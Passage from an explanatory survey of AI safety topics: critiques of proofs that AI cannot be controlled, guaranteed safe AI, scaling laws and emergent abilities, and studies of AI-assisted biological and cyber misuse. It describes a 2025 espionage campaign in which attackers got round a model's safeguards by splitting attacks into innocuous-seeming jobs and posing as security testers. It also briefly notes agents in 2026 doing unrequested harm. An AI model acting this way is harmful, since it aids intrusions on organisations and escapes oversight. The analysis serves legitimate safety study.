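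A proof does not have to go through such cases one by one. We can prove in one line that adding any whole number to itself gives an even number, although there are infinitely many whole numbers. The proof relies on a regularity in the numbers, and a programmer can likewise write a program to have regularities that a proof can use. Training, however, selects a neural network's weights for low error, whether or not anyone can prove anything about the result. This weakens CSER's reply, although the finished network is a particular program and no theorem rules out proofs about it.

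Alfonseca and colleagues make the related objection that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They say a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. This objection may hold for a proof about everything the machine does, but it is less convincing against a proof about one component, such as the software that controls whether a command reaches the outside world.

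### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs and that people could in theory design a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He notes that about 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference, while at most 100 attended a safety workshop there. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they do only about 9 per cent of the work. From this he infers a 91 per cent chance that the first AGI will be an "arbitrary AI" in the sense of Rice's theorem.

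The arithmetic is right, but the estimate does not support the conclusion. Attendance at a workshop is a poor measure of who will build AGI or how. More importantly, Rice's theorem does not apply to a program merely because its developers were careless. A badly designed program is still a particular program, and an engineer can examine it. Carelessness makes verification harder and less likely, but for practical reasons.

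Yampolskiy also argues that each kind of control described earlier fails. He illustrates the four kinds with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Some orders contradict themselves, so no system can obey them all |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Trades control against safety and guarantees neither |
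| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet | Trades control against safety and guarantees neither |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because exercise would do the passenger good | The AI decides, so people are not in control |

Only the objection to explicit control is a proof. Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order, so no system can obey every possible order. But no action would carry out this order, and failing to carry it out endangers nobody. A self-driving car that replies that the order makes no sense, but stops whenever its passenger tells it to, is under control for every purpose a passenger has.

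Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is a plausibility argument. He considers Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. He replies that these improved people would not be us, so the AI would serve them at our expense. This is a serious worry, because nobody knows how far their values would be from ours. But he also argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise its advice would be little use. That does not follow, because an adviser who shares our values can still know things we don't, just as a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants is useful because she knows which drug will work.

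For implicit and aligned control, Yampolskiy sketches curves in which control falls as capability rises, but gives no measurements or derivation. His argument about malicious users is better. It rests on the conflict between obeying users and preventing misuse, which the email agent illustrated. This conflict is real, but it is between people. When the agent refused to carry out the dishonest colleague's fraud, the colleague lost some control over it, while its developer and the firm kept theirs.

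Yampolskiy adds impossibility theorems from many other fields. One is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. He argues that controlling AI would require solving several such problems and is therefore impossible. This follows only if control requires a perfect solution to each, and imperfect ones may be enough. Voters have been able to remove governments, for example, using voting rules that don't meet all of Arrow's conditions.

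Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies the reasoning of Yudkowsky's chess example to every decision of a superintelligent system. He argues that a person who could predict all of these decisions would be as intelligent as the system, and by definition no person is. He accepts that people may still predict outcomes, or predict actions better than chance. The proof has the same exception as Turing's challenge, because someone who could run a copy of the system could predict its decisions without being as intelligent as it is.

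An action can be checked even if it cannot be predicted. A chess website cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but it can guarantee that the move will be legal by rejecting illegal moves before they take effect. The same approach could work for an AI system wherever people can write a rule for which actions are allowed and block the rest in time. Yampolskiy's proof therefore does not show that overseers cannot stop a system from doing what they have forbidden.

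He similarly argues that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His reason is that a human mind has a finite number of states and some possible minds have more, so no person could fully understand those minds. No person could keep track of every state of such a mind, but people routinely understand systems with far more states than a brain by leaving out detail. An engineer can explain why a boiler burst from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. A short explanation of an AI's decision could leave out something dangerous in some cases, but we can't identify those cases by counting states.

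Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible but that people can still work towards safer AI. He considers merely safer AI inadequate, because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and it would also count against any other technology with a small chance of causing extinction.

### Assurance without proof

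People already rely on many machines that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that no one can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet we use phones every day with justified confidence. They question whether that confidence would extend to superintelligence.

Aviation regulators, for example, expect designers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not establish this, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flight for a single aircraft. Designers instead combine tests of components with an analysis of how they fail together. If three independent components each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all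 three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

The calculation depends on the components being independent, which is hard to ensure with AI. Two monitoring models that learned from similar data may miss the same attack. The system may also change the conditions in which it is used. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of drivers who behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that a safety record from before the change no longer applies. Hackers, unlike metal parts, also look for weaknesses that testers missed, and a misaligned AI might too. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

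### Guaranteed safe AI as a test case

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide mathematical guarantees as well as tests. The group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. They define a guaranteed safe system as an AI combined with three other parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

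One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence, and the world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. The specification forbids sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, and the verifier must establish that the risk is below a set limit before the machine makes anything. The AI can be as opaque as any other neural network, because the verifier can check its outputs. This avoids Rice's theorem, since the verifier may reject whatever it cannot prove safe. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The paper notes that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, and its authors hope that AI systems will learn to find the proofs.

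The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 10,000 steps, the guarantee is about 99 per cent if ε is one in a million but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, although the proof is just as rigorous. An agent that acts for months in a company or a city takes a great many steps, and nobody knows how to measure ε for a model of human society.

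Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also represent uncertain behavior as a set of possibilities, and the verifier can require safety in all of them. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a burglar needs to understand only one way into a building, while the person who guarantees that it is secure must understand all of them. An AI's knowledge of the world could also be accurate but exist only as weights that no person can read, which would not give people a model they could audit.

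Writing the specification may be even harder. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the defender has a precise account of harm, but nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a "vague predicate", because people disagree about which cases count. Developers can substitute something measurable, but a system that optimises the substitute may find ways to satisfy it while doing harm, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory. The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples vary greatly in precision. For a system that translates software from one programming language to another, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. For household robots, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined.

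Others had raised similar doubts before the proposal appeared. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that proofs about computation apply to ideal computers, while real ones obey physical laws that scientists may revise. He also quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warned that it may be impossible even to define precisely where an AI system ends and its environment begins. Seshia later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal. He has long argued that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they cannot specify it for the parts. For example, it is hard to define what it means for a car's vision software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to require that the car not hit one.

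The most achievable guarantees cover narrow properties that can be defined without reference to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that no one can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted places, and switches that let people turn off AI hardware remotely. Each would make a barrier around an AI system more reliable without any proof about the system's aims. Even these guarantees depend on a model of the hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the systems' chips.

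## Scaling laws and the argument over sudden abilities, 2020 to 2024

Nobody can yet prove what a large neural network will do, so developers who want to predict this must extrapolate from smaller networks. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers learned that extrapolation works well for a model's loss, but they disagreed about how well it works for a model's abilities. GPT-3, Gopher and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and their scores are no guide to what current systems can do. But forecasters still rely on the formulas and arguments from those years.

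### A formula for the loss

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

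L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, nearly all of which are weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the constants.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "She ordered a cup of" may continue with "tea" or "coffee". The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to its limited amount of training text. Both terms shrink more and more slowly as the model and its training text grow. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, halving the second term takes a model about 8 times as large, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text.

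The other published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with this loss typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about one in seven.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computing power as training Chinchilla. Its size term is smaller than Chinchilla's, at 0.052, but its data term is larger, at 0.251, so its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test this kind of prediction. The model was more than four times as large as any used in the fit, and it beat Gopher on most of the tasks they tried. On MMLU, a set of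 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

The constants themselves were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded its constants too much, and that its fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also reported margins of error so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula is

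L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. The two versions differ by less than 0.04 at Chinchilla's size, but their estimates of the loss that no amount of scaling can remove differ by more than 0.12. Curves that nearly agree within the range of the data can therefore disagree far beyond it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's whole dataset well, but that when researchers fit it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in computing power grows.

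Even so, people predicted loss much better than they predicted test scores. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters estimated future best scores on MMLU, and their average forecast was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast in March 2022, more than a year early.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

A year later, OpenAI published forecasts that it had made for a much larger model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers fitted a curve of loss against training compute, C, using models that had taken at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's:

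L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c corresponds to E in the DeepMind formula. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own computer code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss fell very close to the curve.

The engineers also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law, and it registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The engineers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate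 for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This was a real forecast of something people care about, but it covered only problems that the smaller models sometimes solved, because the method extrapolates from their pass rates. OpenAI could not use it for problems that every small model always failed, where a new ability would be most surprising. The company also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

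OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth making when the odds were good but the result was bad, or the reverse. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

The report gives no advance forecasts for the exams that made GPT-4 famous. On a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. In points, the scores were 298 and 213 out of 400, a rise of 40 per cent. Many human candidates score between those two figures, so a moderate gain in points produced a large rise in rank. How sudden the improvement looks depends on the scale used, and researchers were already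 debating this by then.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that large models combine predictable loss with surprising abilities. They said this happens because averages hide changes in particular skills, and compared it to the weather, which is easier to predict for a season than for a given day.

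Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. OpenAI had trained no version between the last two sizes, so these results don't show whether accuracy would have jumped at some point or risen steadily over the thirteenfold increase in size.

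Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can plot a curve for an ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Ganguli and colleagues thought that smooth scaling laws would make the problem worse in one respect, because investors could be confident that a larger model would be better in general even when its makers didn't know which specific abilities it would have.

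In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of score against scale, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some scale, then rises well above that level. The researchers collected dozens of examples and measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

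On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero until it reached 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations, about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues accepted that better data or training methods can lower such thresholds.

Their other main example is Word in Context, in which a model sees the same word in two sentences and must decide whether it has the same meaning in both. Given only one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes of around 5 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3's developers, who knew the model best, had suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM did better than guessing without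 any such changes, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's flat results.

Some methods of drawing out a model's abilities also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations, so a team that tried this on small models would reasonably have given it up.

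Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true of the flat score, but a forecaster might extrapolate another measure that had been improving all along. On six tasks with apparent jumps, Wei and colleagues found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while the score stayed flat. They also warned that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could make steady progress look sudden.

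### Whether the jump comes from the measure

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a general objection. They argued that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure, and that the same answers show steady, predictable progress when scored with smoother measures.

Suppose an answer has 10 tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. An exact-match test, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, gives an average score of p^10. By contrast, the average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

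| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The exact-match score jumps even though the model itself improves gradually. Between the first two rows, the share of tokens the model gets right rises by 30 percentage points, but its exact-match score stays near the bottom of the chart. Between the last two rows, the share rises by less than 10 points, and the exact-match score rises by 55.

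Small tests make the effect stronger. A model in the first row answers about one question in a thousand correctly, but on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argued that some emergent abilities disappear with better statistics, even without a new measure. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval avoided both problems by using many attempts per problem to measure low pass rates and by working with their logarithm. The logarithm of p^10 is 10 times the logarithm of p, so it doesn't have the sharp bend of the exact-match score.

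The calculation explains arithmetic well, but it doesn't explain multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to multiply. Wei and colleagues had already noted that emergence also occurs on such tests. These tests have a different threshold, because a model scores a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. If the right option has a probability of 0.35, the model is correct when the others have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, but wrong when one of them has 0.40. Schaeffer and other colleagues concluded in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a forecaster must know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one. A jump on such a test may still come from the measure,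 but knowing this is not enough to forecast the jump.

The 2023 paper shows that one explanation of the jumps, an abrupt change inside the model, is often unnecessary. This does not justify the suggestion, in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that the paper might end the concern about emergent abilities. The paper's smooth curves describe models that already existed, and it is easier to find a measure that makes past progress look smooth than to choose one beforehand and use it to predict how the next model will perform.

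### Thresholds that remained

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied by training more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were large models with little training or small ones with a lot. This helps explain why some small models could do things that Wei and colleagues had seen only in large ones.

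On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually. The question format does not explain the difference, because one of the eight tests also consisted of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues suggested that the four tests were harder.

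They then checked whether the threshold came from the measure by scoring the two sets of exam questions in continuous ways. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option, which also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. For each option, one takes the difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, squares it, and adds up the results. Lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

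(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the Brier score improved, as sceptics of emergence would expect, but it got no better than 0.75. A model can reach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning which answers are right. The early part of the smooth curve therefore gave no sign of the ability the test was meant to measure.

Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their formula, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss drops below a threshold η, then rises as the loss keeps falling. The curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping vertically. Someone observing models just past the bend would have had some warning of further improvement, but very little if they had only the models before it.

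The researchers used continuous measures only on the two sets of exam questions, so the choice of measure may still matter for the word problems. Losses are also comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way and train on similar data, so another developer cannot use 2.2 as a warning level. The researchers found the threshold by training models on both sides of it, and they did not offer a way to calculate where the threshold for a new ability will be. They also warned that larger models might not have any new abilities.

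### Averages and individual tasks

Meanwhile, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to go from loss to test scores by calculation. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They first predicted a model's loss from its compute and its ratio of training tokens to parameters, then used the loss to predict its average error rate on a set of tests:

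error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are estimated from smaller models. Those estimates, made with 20 times less compute than the largest model needed, predicted its average error on 17 tests to within 1 percentage point. Predicting only its loss was possible with 300 times less compute than it needed.

The paper noted that error on individual tasks could be difficult to predict. An average might be easier to predict because the forecasting errors can partly cancel. If forecasts for 17 tests are each typically wrong by 4 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average is typically wrong by only about 1 point. This cancellation does not help a supervisor who needs to know about one particular ability.

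The choice of tests also made the problem easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tests and kept those on which at least one model with only 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 percentage points. This is sensible for studying trends, because scores at the level of guessing have no trend to fit, but it removes the tests on which small models fail completely, where an emergent ability would show up. Their result is good evidence that developers can predict how much better a model will get at things small models can already partly do, but hardly any evidence about whether they can predict abilities that small models lack.

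### Abilities that count only when complete

Partial success is useful for many purposes. A translation with two mistakes is better than one with five, so a translator can use a curve that shows mistakes falling steadily. But some of the abilities that matter most for safety are pass or fail. If breaking into a company's network requires getting ten steps right, an agent that usually completes eight has not broken in, and the company's managers will want to know when a model can complete all ten.

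A smooth curve for the accuracy of each step is of limited help to them, because even a fairly precise forecast can leave them unsure whether the next model will be dangerous. Suppose a developer forecasts that the model will get each step right 95 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of completing the break-in is between 39 and 90 per cent. For a task of 50 steps, the range is from under 1 per cent to about 60 per cent.

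The same thing happens when the pass mark applies to a score instead of a chain of steps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in general terms. Suppose a model needs 60 points to succeed, and its scores on repeated attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. When its average score rises from 50 to 70, its success rate rises from 2 per cent to 98 per cent. A forecaster must know the pass mark, and nobody has published one for a real crime.

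An agent may also become dangerous well before its exact-match score looks impressive. If it completes the ten steps only 11 per cent of the time, it has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, provided that its failures don't stop it from trying again and nobody notices them. The smooth measure can show a model approaching that point while its pass rate is still too low for a small test to detect. This is a reason to test more carefully, but it doesn't show when the model will become dangerous.

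By the end of 2024, Schaeffer and his colleagues had established that a sudden rise on a chart is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and that a flat line is weak evidence that nothing is improving. Du and colleagues had established that a better measure does not always remove the surprise, since on some tests the models showed no sign of the ability on either kind of measure until their loss had fallen far enough. These findings are compatible, and neither resolved Wei and colleagues' practical worry that a model could acquire an ability its makers had not foreseen, whether or not anything abrupt had happened inside it. OpenAI and Gadre's team had shown that developers could forecast some scores, provided smaller models already had some success at the task. None of these studies had predicted, before training, the scale at which a model would first do something that all smaller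 models had failed to do.

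## What people can do with AI: trials and real misuse, 2023 to 2026

Scaling laws and benchmarks describe how models perform on their own, but serious harm usually also requires a person. The person supplies the goal, persistence and physical access, and the AI system supplies knowledge, speed and labour. For example, a model can explain a laboratory procedure, but a person has to carry it out. A fraudster with a million phone numbers could use a model to chat with far more of their owners than he could alone.

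Human intent also changes what happens after a failure. A clerk whose agent refuses a task will probably do the job another way, while someone planning a crime may reword the request, open a new account or switch to another company's model. Some agents did harm in 2026 that nobody had asked for, but in misuse a person chooses the harm and keeps looking for a way to do it.

### How researchers measure uplift

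Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative. Researchers usually measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to two groups, one allowed to use AI and the internet and the other only the internet. The result depends on what the comparison group can use, since a chatbot may help people a lot if they otherwise have only a textbook, but little if they already have a search engine. It also depends on the outcome measured, such as a test score, a written plan or a finished piece of work, and on the participants' skill, since a result for students may not hold for professional chemists.

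A large relative gain can be a small absolute one. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, the chance would quadruple but rise by only 0.3 percentage points. If it raised an experienced team's chance from 30 to 45 per cent, the chance would grow by only half but rise by 15 points. Novices would then add more successes in total only if more than 50 of them tried for every such team.

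Small gains can also compound. If a plan has five independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50 per cent chance, the plan works about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance of every step to 70 per cent, the plan works about 17 per cent of the time, so a 1.4-fold gain on each step becomes a more than fivefold gain overall. But if one of the five steps is obtaining a rare material, with a 5 per cent chance whether or not the person has AI, the plan's chance of success rises from 0.3 to only 1.2 per cent, a nearly fourfold gain.

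### Biology on paper and at the bench

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials. In a 2024 exercise, 15 teams played attackers, some with the web and a language model and others with the web alone. Anthropic ran the other trial with 30 experts and Claude 3. Neither found a significant difference, though trials this small can miss all but large effects. A year later, Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold gain with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Partly because of the Opus 4 result, the company released that model under stricter safeguards.

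Two larger studies published in February 2026 seem to disagree. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that the novices were as skilled as the experts.

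Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well novices could do laboratory work. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

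The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no significant effect. But with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

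After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would have compounded to about 2.9. One likely reason the estimate was lower is that the tasks are not independent, since people who are clumsy at one tend to be clumsy at the next.

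The gap between a fourfold gain and a 1.4-fold gain makes sense given what each study measured. Zhang's participants had to find the right answer, which a model can often supply directly. Hong's had to keep cells alive, and much of the skill this takes is tacit, learned by watching and practising. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices may not know enough to notice.

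These figures describe the models of mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026, it treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Two more versions have followed.

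This was a company's judgment of its own product, based partly on written exercises. Nobody had tried to make a weapon with the product. According to an unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, participants writing a virology protocol made an average of 11.6 critical errors with only the internet, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. A protocol with four critical errors still fails, but an expert could find and fix them more easily than a novice could.

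*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic was less sure about beginners, finding it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level training could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic has therefore recently tested whether a model can replace scarce experts on a well-funded team. Treating a model as capable is a precaution that a company can take without measuring the capability.

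### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers don't need a laboratory, so they don't face the obstacles that stopped Hong's participants. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs programs, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

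The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep.

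Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. The company based this estimate on the volume and speed of the requests, and outsiders cannot check it. Claude's results were also unreliable. Some passwords it reported obtaining didn't work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Humans did a small share of the work, but that share included every decision that made the operation espionage rather than a security test.

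Less skilled criminals were also benefiting from AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported that someone with only basic coding skills had been selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By the following year, the methods of the espionage campaign had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by state agencies, criminal groups and individuals from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a thief used a software supplier to reach about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the copying of access credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The report has no comparison group, so this is an expert opinion about uplift rather than a measurement.

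### Persuasion

Some plans depend on changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared each change in agreement with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

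The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

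| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
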